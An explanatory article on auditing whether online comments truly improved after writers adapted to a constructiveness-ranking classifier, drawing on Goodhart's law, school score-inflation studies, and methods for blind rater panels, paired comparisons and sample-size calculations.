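# Out-of-band audits and reader outcomes: checking whether content really improved after producers adapted to a quality ranking

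## How producers adapt to a quality score, and why the score then stops proving quality

A quality ranking orders online content by a score for some desirable property, such as how constructive or respectful the content is. Most social media platforms instead rank by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments and shares they expect a post to draw. Quality rankings are less common, but some have been used outside the laboratory. *A Case Study of In-House Competition for Ranking Constructive Comments* (Kobayashi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Yahoo! JAPAN News adopted for its reader comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five alternative rankings on people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign, two of which sorted posts by qualities such as curiosity and reasoning.

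A producer is anyone who makes the ranked content, such as a publisher, a commenter, a party's social media team, or an AI system. Producers mostly want an audience, and the ranking determines how large an audience they get, so they have good reason to find out what raises their score. Once they know, a rising score may mean that the content has improved or only that it looks better to the scorer.

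### One cycle on a news site

A news site might rank reader comments by a classifier's score for constructiveness. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, used one from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They define a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points that deepen the reader's understanding of the topic, without being disrespectful or provocative. According to the paper's model card, between three and ten people tagged each training comment, and the label was the share who called it constructive, so a comment that six out of ten people called constructive was labelled 0.6. The classifier then predicts that share for comments nobody has tagged. The news site could multiply the prediction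 by 100 and call the result points.

Constructiveness is the construct, the quality the site's operators want but cannot observe directly. The points are the ranking score, the number that represents the construct and determines what readers see.

In January the site switches the ranking on. Readers see the top three comments under each article and have to click through for the rest. (Yahoo! JAPAN News has the same layout, and the articles on which Kobayashi and colleagues tested their rankings averaged more than 3,000 comments each, so a place in the top three is valuable.) Regular commenters soon notice which comments reach the top, and they don't need to see the classifier's code to do so. Some start to edit their comments before posting, and by June the average score has climbed from 48 to 54.

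Now look at two of those edits. Both commenters began with the same draft, worth 40 points: "Closing Mill Street to cars is a mistake. The shops will suffer." The first commenter changed it to this:

> Closing Mill Street to cars is a mistake. The shops will suffer, because two of them sell furniture and the nearest car park is half a mile away. The council's own delivery survey counts 300 vans a week on that street.

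The second commenter changed it to this:

> Great discussion, and I respect everyone's point of view. Closing Mill Street to cars is a mistake, though there are valid arguments on both sides. The shops will suffer.

Both edited comments now score 55. The first edit improves the construct itself, because it gives readers a reason they can weigh and a source they can look up. The second is mimicry, a change that raises the ranking score without raising the construct. The draft wasn't rude to begin with, and the edit mentions "valid arguments on both sides" without giving any. Inventing the delivery survey would be a worse kind of mimicry, and it would also score 55 because the classifier's only input is the comment.

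The site's dashboard shows only the average. If the same people are commenting on the same sort of articles as before, then, in points,

rise in average score = real gain + mimicry.

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 comments gained 15 points each and the rest stayed the same. The average would rise by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, which matches the climb from 48 to 54. It would rise by the same amount whether all 400 commenters added reasons or all 400 added pleasantries, so we can't tell from the average how much of the gain came from each.

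### How much mimicry a scorer lets through

Fifteen points for a few polite phrases is a high estimate. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a similar trick on a language-model system that marks students' short answers in a test of personal and professional skills. They added one stock sentence to each of 545 answers, in which the student promised to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental. The average mark rose from 3.11 to 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which would be about 4 points on the news site's scale. Pasting the whole answer a second time lowered the average mark to 2.82, although an earlier scorer, in a study they cite, gave almost a full extra point on a six-point scale for doing the same.

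A carefully built scorer resists some of the crudest tricks. But Walsh and Ivan chose one sentence in advance and tried it once, whereas commenters on a ranked site try hundreds of things and keep what works, so the four-point effect is probably closer to the minimum than the maximum.

Producers can also game a score through length. In preliminary experiments, Kobayashi and colleagues noticed that long comments tended to score as constructive when they were not. They had people label nearly 10,000 more long comments and began to track accuracy on long comments separately. One candidate model beat the baseline overall, 83.6 to 81.6 on a measure of ranking accuracy with a maximum of 100, but lost to it on long comments, 82.2 to 86.7. A site that looked only at the overall figure would have installed a model that ranked long comments less accurately, and length is the easiest thing for commenters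 to change.

A scorer and human readers can also disagree about what "constructive" means. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) asked 103 people in India and the United States, and GPT-4, now an old model, to pick the more constructive comment in each pair. One comment weighed contrasting viewpoints and the other argued in a straight line from facts. Both people and GPT-4 leaned towards the first kind, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times more likely than people to choose it. GPT-4's explanations tended to cite politeness and balance, while people put more weight on logic and facts than it did. A commenter can therefore raise their score by sounding more polite and balanced without giving readers more of what they value, as in the second Mill Street comment.

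### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Social scientists described this pattern long before anyone ranked comments with software. Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is the claim that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*).

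Schools have their own version, called score inflation, in which scores on a high-stakes test rise faster than learning does. In all these cases, we can no longer infer quality from the score. Quality may have fallen, stayed the same, or risen.

### The 2018 Facebook feed change

Facebook's News Feed is a large real-world example. In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of News Feed, announced that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal company documents, reported how Facebook scored those interactions. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were.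 The weighted count was meant to measure meaningful interaction, but the reported point values did not distinguish a warm comment from a furious one.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Posts about self-care and animals were struggling to break through. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement,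 and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

Most of this is testimony from interested parties. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Nobody had a comparison group of parties under the old ranking. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reported figures from the tracking firm NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had moved up, but a new ranking can produce that result by promoting articles that publishers would have written anyway. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, pointing out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, the Polish account describes adaptation in the strict sense, because the same producer made different content and said why. Lars Backstrom, a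 Facebook vice president of engineering, also acknowledged to the Journal that any optimisation will get exploited in some ways.

According to the documents, tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments, which was a good part of what the company wanted from it. But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. The surveys matter for an auditor because their answers were not part of the point system.

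### Why the same scorer cannot settle it

The easiest response to a doubtful rise is to rerun the classifier on the January and June comments. This reproduces the 6 points and adds no information, because the classifier will give each comment the same score as before, including 55 for both Mill Street edits.

A close copy of the scorer is hardly a better check. A site might train a second classifier on the same tagged comments, or ask the same language model the same question in new words. Long, courteous comments were often constructive in the training data, so the second scorer will pick up much the same shortcuts as the first. If it gives stock phrases four-fifths of the credit that the first one did, a 15-point gain from mimicry alone shows up as 12 points, and the site takes this for confirmation. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated producers adapting to a language model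 ranker and used a quality judge from a different model family. It found that closeness to the winning style tracked judged quality less well after 20 rounds in all six subject areas.

Evidence from before the launch has a different weakness, which is that writers haven't yet adapted to the score. Saltz and colleagues showed readers the comments that Jigsaw's classifier ranked highest for a political op-ed, and the readers found them more informative and more trustworthy than comments in the newspaper's own order. But those comments came from a public New York Times page, and their writers had no reason to write for the classifier. The result is good evidence that the score could pick well among comments nobody had adapted to it, but not among comments written after people have spent six months seeing which ones rank highest.

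Ordinary A/B tests, in which a company shows two groups of users different rankings and compares the results, share this problem. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why such tests measure the effect on producers badly: it is hard to split producers into separate groups, and they often take a while to adapt. Stray and colleagues think polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted their rankings, partly because creators would respond to the new incentives. They could not test this because their browser extension changed the feeds of only a few thousand volunteers, far too few for any creator to notice.

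An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the loop. An out-of-band audit uses measures, raters or data that play no part in the ranking and that producers do not see. Kobayashi and colleagues came close to running one. They asked three experts from the comment service to rank whole lists of comments by which list the service ought to show, leaving constructiveness aside. Lists sorted by predicted constructiveness had an average rank of 1.77 out of four, with 1 being best, ahead of lists sorted by length (2.20), by likes and dislikes (2.61) and by date (3.42). The experts answered a different question from the one behind the classifier's training labels, as they should in an audit. But the test was designed to choose which model to install. To be useful as an audit, it would have had to be repeated a year later, on comments from people who had been writing under the ranking.

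Several checks can help show whether the comments really improved. A holdout panel consists of human raters whose judgements never feed the ranking and whose criteria producers do not see. It shows whether these raters also find the June comments better than the January ones. Rotation means replacing the audit's questions or measures on a schedule, so that the auditor can see whether the gain also appears on a question nobody has had time to learn. A randomised experiment assigns commenters to different ranking rules by chance, which helps separate the effect of the ranking from other causes, such as people calming down after an election.

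Reader outcomes are the effects of comments on the people who read them, rather than properties of the text. Readers might be better off because they have more accurate beliefs about Mill Street, for instance, or because they feel that other commenters respect them.

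## Deciding what would count as a real gain

The news site's auditor has to write down what would count as a better comment before choosing raters or questions. Otherwise, the site's managers can dismiss a bad result by saying that the audit measured the wrong thing, and the auditor will have no earlier definition to cite in response.

Researchers who study school tests have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, because governments reward and punish schools for their test scores. They use the word "target" for what people want to conclude from a score, such as how much mathematics the students know. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, call clarifying the target the essential first step in finding an audit measure. They concede that this may seem trite but report considerable disagreement about the target in practice, partly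 because people concentrate on the test and lose sight of what it was for.

The classifier's training labels are an inadequate target for the news site, because a tagger could easily call a comment constructive even though it cites an invented survey. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, makes a similar argument about schools, where officials take a state's curriculum standards as the target. He imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires people who went to school in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three places have had different mathematics standards, but the employer expects everyone to be able to use mathematics in the forms in which it comes up at work. A reader trying to make up their mind about Mill Street likewise has no interest in how the taggers' instructions were worded. Koretz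 (2005) argues that aligning a test with the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation, and a classifier's scores could also be inflated even if it agreed perfectly with its taggers.

People can also reasonably want different things from the comments. The site's editors may mostly want fewer insults, while some readers want facts. A written target settles whose question the audit will answer. For the news site it might look like this:

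> Comments posted in June under local news articles give readers more specific and more accurate reasons to weigh than those posted in January, and are no ruder. Length and courtesy phrases do not count either way.

### Elements and weights

In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed comparing a test with its target by breaking both into performance elements. The term is deliberately loose and covers anything that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Knowing how to find the slope of a line is an element of a mathematics test, and so is being comfortable with multiple-choice questions.

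If π₁, π₂ and so on stand for a student's performance on each element, the score ζ is some function of them:

ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ).

The test weight of element i is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes when performance on that element changes and everything else stays the same. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the test weights are the weights in the sum. With a classifier or a language model they vary from comment to comment, since a polite phrase may help a blunt comment and do nothing for one that already has four. An auditor can still estimate them by changing one thing in many comments and scoring the comments again. Walsh and Ivan did this, in effect, with their stock sentence.

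Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the target. There is no formula for this one. Koretz and Béguin say that people usually specify inference weights vaguely and incompletely, so someone has to sit down and decide them. Comparing the two weights then sorts the elements into three sets:

| Set | Test weight | Inference weight | In New York's eighth-grade mathematics test | In the comment ranking |
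|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and relevant | Above zero | Above zero | Finding the angles that parallel lines make with a line crossing them | Giving specific reasons |
| Relevant but untested | Zero | Above zero | Understanding that arithmetic, algebra and graphs can show the same information | Citing a survey that really exists |
| Tested but irrelevant | Above zero | Zero | Recognising a familiar style of question | Adding "I respect everyone's point of view" |

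The New York examples come from Koretz, who found that in the first four years of its programme the state tested the angles six times and never tested the standard on multiple representations.

Any test of a broad subject leaves out a lot. This does little harm as long as nobody is trying to raise the score, because students who do well on the tested part usually do well on the rest. The same is probably true of comments. Before the ranking, most people who cited a delivery survey had presumably seen one. But E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, warned in 1951 that widespread use of a test would itself weaken its correlation with what educators ultimately cared about. A classifier's accuracy at launch depends on the same kind of correlation.

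### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz and his co-authors distinguish two ways, besides outright cheating, in which teachers inflate scores. Reallocation means moving effort to material the test emphasises and away from relevant material it omits or gives little weight. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of scoring guides in which one teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Coaching means spending effort on incidental details of the test.

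The standard example of coaching involves Pythagoras' theorem. Test questions on it tend to use right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers, because students can't work out most square roots by hand. A test-preparation book for Massachusetts therefore advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who memorises these can answer such a question without knowing the theorem.

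Commenters can do both. Suppose that a perfect judge marks each comment out of 10 for specific reasons and out of 10 for accuracy, and that the target is the average of the two marks. The classifier's score depends on the reasons it detects, and it ignores accuracy. Here is one commenter in January, followed by three ways they might have changed by June:

| | Reasons, as the classifier reads them | Reasons, in fact | Accuracy | Target |
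|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| June, after reallocation | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| June, after coaching | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| June, after a real gain | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

The commenter who reallocated effort stopped checking facts and used the time to think of more reasons. The classifier measures those reasons correctly, and the mistake is to treat that measurement as a score for the whole comment. The commenter who wanted easy points learnt that phrases like "valid arguments on both sides" tend to appear in well-reasoned comments, and added some. In that case the classifier's measurement of the reasons is itself wrong.

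An auditor needs different questions to catch the two. A content audit item, a term from Koretz and Béguin, covers relevant material that the original test leaves out. On the news site, an auditor could check whether the council's delivery survey exists and whether it counts 300 vans. A style audit item covers the same material as the original test but in an unfamiliar form. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) suggests testing Pythagoras' theorem with a calculator question whose answer is not a whole number. For comments, an auditor could delete the courtesies and ask raters to list the reasons that remain.

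Neither kind of item is enough by itself. The commenter who reallocated would score 7 on a question about reasons, which would confirm a gain that the target doesn't show. The coached commenter and the one who really improved would both score 6 on a check of accuracy, so that check couldn't distinguish them.

Material for style items is also easier to find than material for content items. Koretz and Béguin note that repeated features stand out when you lay several years of a test side by side, but you can only notice a small omission if you keep in mind everything the test could have asked. They would put audit items inside the live test, and they also recommend reading test-preparation materials to see which patterns teachers have already spotted. The equivalent for a news site would be to read what commenters tell each other about getting to the top.

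### What an outside test showed in schools

Schools provide the best evidence on how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Most of it comes from comparing state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test taken by samples of students across the country. Teachers rarely prepare students for NAEP because it has no consequences for them. Trained consultants, rather than the students' own teachers, give the test, and each student answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover more material.

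If students have learnt more, they should do better on both the high-stakes test and the audit test. The audit gap is the gain on the high-stakes test minus the gain on the audit test, measured on comparable scales. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made the scales comparable by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. They avoided pass rates because one test can be harder to pass than another, and because pass rates miss any change among students far above or below the pass mark. A site that reported the share of comments scoring above 50 would have the same problems.

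Texas reported gains on its state test so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but 0.13 on NAEP, the outside test, an audit gap of 0.18. White fourth graders nationwide gained about 0.05 on NAEP over the same period. So only about 0.08 of the 0.31, roughly a quarter, appeared on NAEP and exceeded the national trend.

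Black and Hispanic students in Texas gained up to 0.49 on the state test, more than white students did, but students of colour gained only 0.15 on NAEP. The racial gap in reading shrank quickly on the state test but hardly moved on NAEP. Score inflation can evidently be worse for some groups than for others, so a news site that wanted to say which commenters had improved most would have to check each group separately.

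Results looked better in fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than students in the rest of the country. Their gains on the state test from 1994 to 1998 were much larger, so scores can be inflated even where students have made real progress.

Other states had larger gaps. In Kentucky, according to studies that Koretz reviews, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. In New York, Koretz and colleagues report that the average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much on the state test in its first three years as it did on NAEP over a four-year period that included them. The state's education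 commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

Ratios like these sound dramatic partly because the NAEP gain was small. Kentucky's ratio for reading would be infinite because its NAEP gain was zero. The gap in standard deviations is a better guide to how much of a score to disbelieve.

Jacob (2009), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems. Koretz describes gaps between state tests and NAEP as common but not universal. Inflation can also occur without severe penalties. Koretz describes a randomised experiment from 1991 in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no sanctions of the kind that later became common. Four years after the district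 changed its test, third-grade mathematics scores were too high by about half a school year.

### The objection that the two tests differ

Shortly after Congress passed No Child Left Behind, which made states hold schools to account for test scores, the board that governs NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state test results. The panel decided that any amount of growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. It reasoned that the two tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways, so a discrepancy should cause concern only if those differences could not explain it.

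Koretz and Béguin answer that the panel mistook the design of the state test for the target. The purpose of school is not to make students better at one format of question. If students improve on questions in the state's usual format but not on the same mathematics in another format, the score is inflated even though the format explains the discrepancy.

This affects how we should read Jacob's study of Texas. Using data on individual questions, Jacob found that differences in skills and format explained why fourth graders gained faster on the state test than on NAEP, but not why eighth graders did. By the panel's reasoning, the fourth-grade result removes the reason to doubt the state test. By Koretz and Béguin's reasoning, whether the extra gain is real depends on which differences produced it. It may be real if the state test covered skills that Texans care about and NAEP left out, but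 not if students had got used to the look of the questions.

The objection has some force, though, because two tests can diverge even when nobody is under pressure. In the 1970s, when the stakes were low, Iowa cohorts' scores fell nearly twice as fast on a standard test taken in eighth grade as on a related test they took a year later. Koretz accepts that most of the NAEP studies can't fully separate inflation from other causes, such as how well each test matches the curriculum. Klein and colleagues quote the testing researcher Robert Linn, who cautioned that a divergence does not prove NAEP right and the state test wrong.

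A gain twice as large on one test as on the other is therefore weak evidence of inflation. Kentucky's results are much stronger evidence, because its legislature had required the state test to reflect NAEP's frameworks, and the gains in mathematics still differed by a factor of four. Low motivation doesn't explain the difference well. Students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but if they try equally little every year, their scores will be too low each time and the trend will be about right.

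The news site should therefore settle these arguments before the audit. If its managers think courtesy phrases are valuable in themselves, they should say so beforehand and give them an inference weight. Otherwise, they can't later excuse an audit gap by saying that their classifier rewards courtesy and the raters don't.

### Better comments or better picking

Even a gain that passes every audit question may not come from producers. A new ranking can improve what readers see by picking better comments from the same set (selection) or by changing what people write (production). Selection is a concern on a ranked site, though it wasn't in the school studies, where teachers couldn't choose which of their students' answers to submit.

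To separate them, the auditor needs comments of two vintages. A vintage is the period in which content was made, before or after producers adapted, so the January comments are one vintage and the June comments another. Let Q(rule, vintage) be the average audit rating of the comments that a ranking rule puts in the top three. Then

Q(new, June) − Q(old, January) = [Q(new, January) − Q(old, January)] + [Q(new, June) − Q(new, January)].

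The first bracket is the effect of selection, because only the rule changes, and the second is the effect of production, because only the comments change.

Suppose the site used to show the newest comments first, and raters gave those comments an average of 40 out of 100 in January. The auditor runs the new ranking on the saved January comments, and its top three average 52. In June, the top three average 55. Readers now see comments rated 15 points higher, but only 3 of those points come from commenters writing better comments. The other 12 come from the ranking selecting better ones.

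Production's contribution can be negative even when the total gain is positive. If the June average were 47 instead of 55, readers would still be getting comments 7 points better than before the launch, but that gain would be 12 points from selection minus 5 lost in production. This can happen without anybody writing worse comments. If enough people add stock phrases, their comments push better ones out of the top three. An auditor can check for this by rating a random sample of all the comments from each vintage. If the random samples are equally good but the top three have got worse, the ranking has become worse at picking good comments.

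The split also depends a little on the order of the steps. Suppose the old rule, newest-first, would have produced an average of 41 in June. Measured under that rule, production accounts for 1 point instead of 3, and selection accounts for the other 14. Both splits are valid, but production under the new rule better reflects what the site's readers gained. The auditor should choose between the two before seeing the numbers.

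Much of the evidence for quality rankings concerns selection alone. Saltz and colleagues, for instance, compared two rules on a single vintage, so their result corresponds to the 12 points in the example and does not measure the 3.

Production includes changes in who is writing. If the most careless commenters leave in April, the June comments will be better even though nobody has learnt anything. Similarly, Klein and colleagues point out that making failing students repeat a year will probably raise the average score in each grade in later years. It makes no difference to the news site's readers whether careless commenters left or reformed. But if the site wants to claim that its ranking teaches people to write better, the written target should cover only people who commented in both months.

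None of this is elaborate, but the site has to save a sample of comments, in full and with their dates, before it turns the ranking on. Afterwards, it can't go back and collect comments that people wrote before they adapted to the ranking.

### Tricks and quality can rise together

A comment can contain both a trick and a better argument, so an auditor who finds the June comments full of "Great discussion" can't yet conclude that they didn't improve. A third person commenting on Mill Street, for example, might have added both the pleasantries and the van count.

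Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, show why this combination could be common. They model creators who compete for readers on a platform that ranks by engagement. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of tricks, g. In the version of the model based on Twitter,

engagement score = q + g,

cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1,

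benefit to the reader = q − g/t + α.

Here γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality, t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of content that took no effort at all. Tricks raise the score as much as quality does and cost less, so creators would use nothing else if they could. The constraint is that readers skip anything that would leave them worse off than not reading. A creator who adds tricks must therefore add enough quality to keep the reader, which is

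q = max(0, g/t − α).

Suppose t = 1, α = 20, and winning a reader is worth 100 to the creator. A post with 40 units of tricks then needs 20 units of quality, and a post with 80 units of tricks needs 60. More generally, Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all readers have the same tolerance and tricks cost the creator something, then for any two posts that creators make in equilibrium, the one with more tricks has at least as much quality. Equilibrium here means that no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

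The proof assumes that readers leave when tricks annoy them. That fits clickbait better than polite comments, which most people can skim past without much irritation. If t were 20 instead of 1, a creator could add 400 units of tricks before needing any quality. So commenters on the news site may feel little pressure to make up for tricks with better arguments.

The paper's evidence from real posts doesn't settle the matter either. It uses a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about tweets in their own feeds, and it treats the author's anger as the trick and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The two are only weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, because people can like an angry tweet just for sharing their anger.

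Still, the model is enough to show that counting tricks can't replace measuring quality. It also gives reason to doubt that a site with fewer tricks must have better content. Again assuming that all readers are equally tolerant, Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality of what people read falls as tricks take more effort. Creators still need tricks to compete, so they put more of their effort into them and less into quality. A news site that made stock phrases harder to get away with might see fewer of them but also weaker arguments.

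The model also separates quality from the reader's benefit, which the written target for the news site did not. With the numbers above, a post with no quality and no tricks gives the reader a benefit of 20, while the post with 60 units of quality and 80 of tricks gives 60 − 80 + 20 = 0. The second post has far higher quality but leaves the reader worse off than the first. If an auditor's target covers only the reasons in a comment, the auditor would record a change from the first post to the second as a real gain, but would have to record a loss if the target were what readers get out of the comments.

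## Rating content with a panel the producers cannot study

With a written target and a saved sample of January comments, the auditor can ask raters whether the June comments are better. Their answers are useful only if they depend on the comments themselves, not on the comments' dates, how the site ranked them or what the auditor hopes to hear.

### Drawing and mixing the sample

The auditor starts with a random sample of all the comments from each month, including those that hardly anyone saw. To separate selection from production, the auditor can also put the top three comments from each month through the same steps.

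The two samples should cover the same topics. If the council holds an election in June, the June comments might be angrier for reasons unrelated to the ranking. So the auditor takes equal numbers from each kind of article, say 40 comments a month on road schemes and 40 on schools. The auditor should match only on things the ranking could not have changed, which excludes length. People may be writing more because they now give more reasons, and an auditor who picked June comments as short as the January ones would then miss part of the improvement.

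Next the auditor removes anything that could reveal a comment's month or its success: the date, the author's name, the likes, the classifier's score and the position on the page. Some clues will survive in the text, such as a mention of last week's storm. Afterward, the auditor can ask the raters to guess which month some of the comments came from. If they are right much more than half the time, they weren't blind to the month.

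The January and June comments then go to the panel in one batch, in random order. If the panel rated each month's comments in that month, raters who had grown stricter by June would make the comments seem to have got worse. In a mixed batch, a rater's strictness or tiredness affects both months about equally, so its effect on the difference cancels. Several people rate each comment without seeing one another's ratings. Nobody may add those ratings to the classifier's training data, because the classifier would then be trained to predict the panel's preferences, and commenters would learn those preferences from the ranking.

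### Questions and raters

The questions should come mostly from the part of the target that the ranking leaves out. For Mill Street they might be:

- How many different reasons does the comment give? Copy out a few words of each.
- If it cites a source, does the source exist, and does it support the claim?
- Does it answer a point from the other side, or only say that there is one?
- Does it insult anyone?

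None of the questions uses the word "constructive", because raters asked to judge constructiveness would probably rely on the same cues as the taggers, including politeness. Copying out the reasons makes it harder for raters to give credit for text that only sounds like an argument. The site keeps the questions secret, though they may eventually become known.

It is better to split the questions about a comment among several raters. Psychologists have documented halo effects in ratings since 1920, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had their automated judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. Courtesy could easily raise a comment's other marks, so one rater could count the reasons while another looks up the sources.

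Who should rate depends on the question. Checking a delivery survey requires someone who knows how to use council records, such as a local reporter. Ordinary readers should judge whether a comment gives reasons, because the target is about what readers can weigh. Experts tend to be more consistent. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), covering 49 assessments, found that experts and peers were more likely than novices to reach the point where further judgements hardly improve reliability. But a panel can be consistent because its members share a professional taste that readers don't have.

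To rate insults and fairness, the panel needs people from both sides of the dispute. Suppose supporters of the closure rate the June comments 10 points higher than the January ones, and opponents rate them 2 points lower. With equal numbers of each, the average rating rises 4 points even though the opponents' ratings fell. The auditor should therefore report the two groups separately and decide beforehand whether a gain has to appear in both.

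### Scores or paired comparisons

A rater can give each comment a score, or look at two comments and say which is better. Scores are quick to collect and easy to average, but one rater's 60 may be another's 75. Comparisons avoid this because there is no scale to disagree about. *Comparative judgement in education research* gives the example of an English teacher who looks at two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Researchers collect many such choices from several assessors and fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece a score θ such that

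P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two comments with equal scores each win half the time, and a comment with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time.

The 2019 meta-analysis found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. (Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1.) *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), which analysed 101 datasets, concluded that ten per piece are generally enough, but recommended aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. For 392 comments a month, ten comparisons per comment would mean 1,960 choices, since each choice covers two comments.

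In a variant that takes less work, the rater picks the best and the worst of four items, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), a study of how positive or negative people find various terms, this method needed three-tenths as many judgements as a rating scale for the same reliability. It would save less work with comments, because four comments take much longer to read than four terms.

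For an audit, though, comparisons have a serious weakness, because changes in style can sway them more than they sway separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a language model had judged the worse of two, rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the model again. The model switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of paired comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. In another test, the two answers were designed to follow their instructions equally well. The models gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of paired comparisons, even though a tie was an option.

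These were language models, and old ones by now, so people may behave differently. Still, a rater who has to choose between two equally well-reasoned comments has little besides tone to decide by. The news site would do better to ask raters for scores on narrow questions. If it wants comparisons for a quality that is hard to score, it could delete the courtesies from the comments first.

### How many raters and how many comments

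People disagree a lot about quality. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used data in which three people rated each of 1,182 AI answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. The correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.36 for whether the language was acceptable and for whether the answer contained invented claims. It was 0.47 for whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check. If r is this correlation, the reliability of the average of k raters is

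R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.36, three raters give a reliability of 0.63 and seven give 0.80.

The number of comments depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Suppose the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a real added reason is worth 10 points to the panel. In the example from January to June, 400 of every 1,000 commenters changed what they wrote. If all 400 had added a real reason, the average would have risen by 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The number of comments needed from each month is

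n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is there, which statisticians call 80% power. For d = 0.2, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392. Halving the gain to 0.1 quadruples the number to 1,568.

This assumes that the comments' scores are independent, which they aren't if a few prolific people wrote many of the comments. To correct for this, the auditor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comments per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between writers. With five comments per person and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the auditor needs about 706 comments a month from 141 people, instead of 392 comments each from a different person. If the same people appear in both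 months, the auditor can compare each person's comments with their own earlier ones, which removes stable differences between writers and reduces the number of comments needed.

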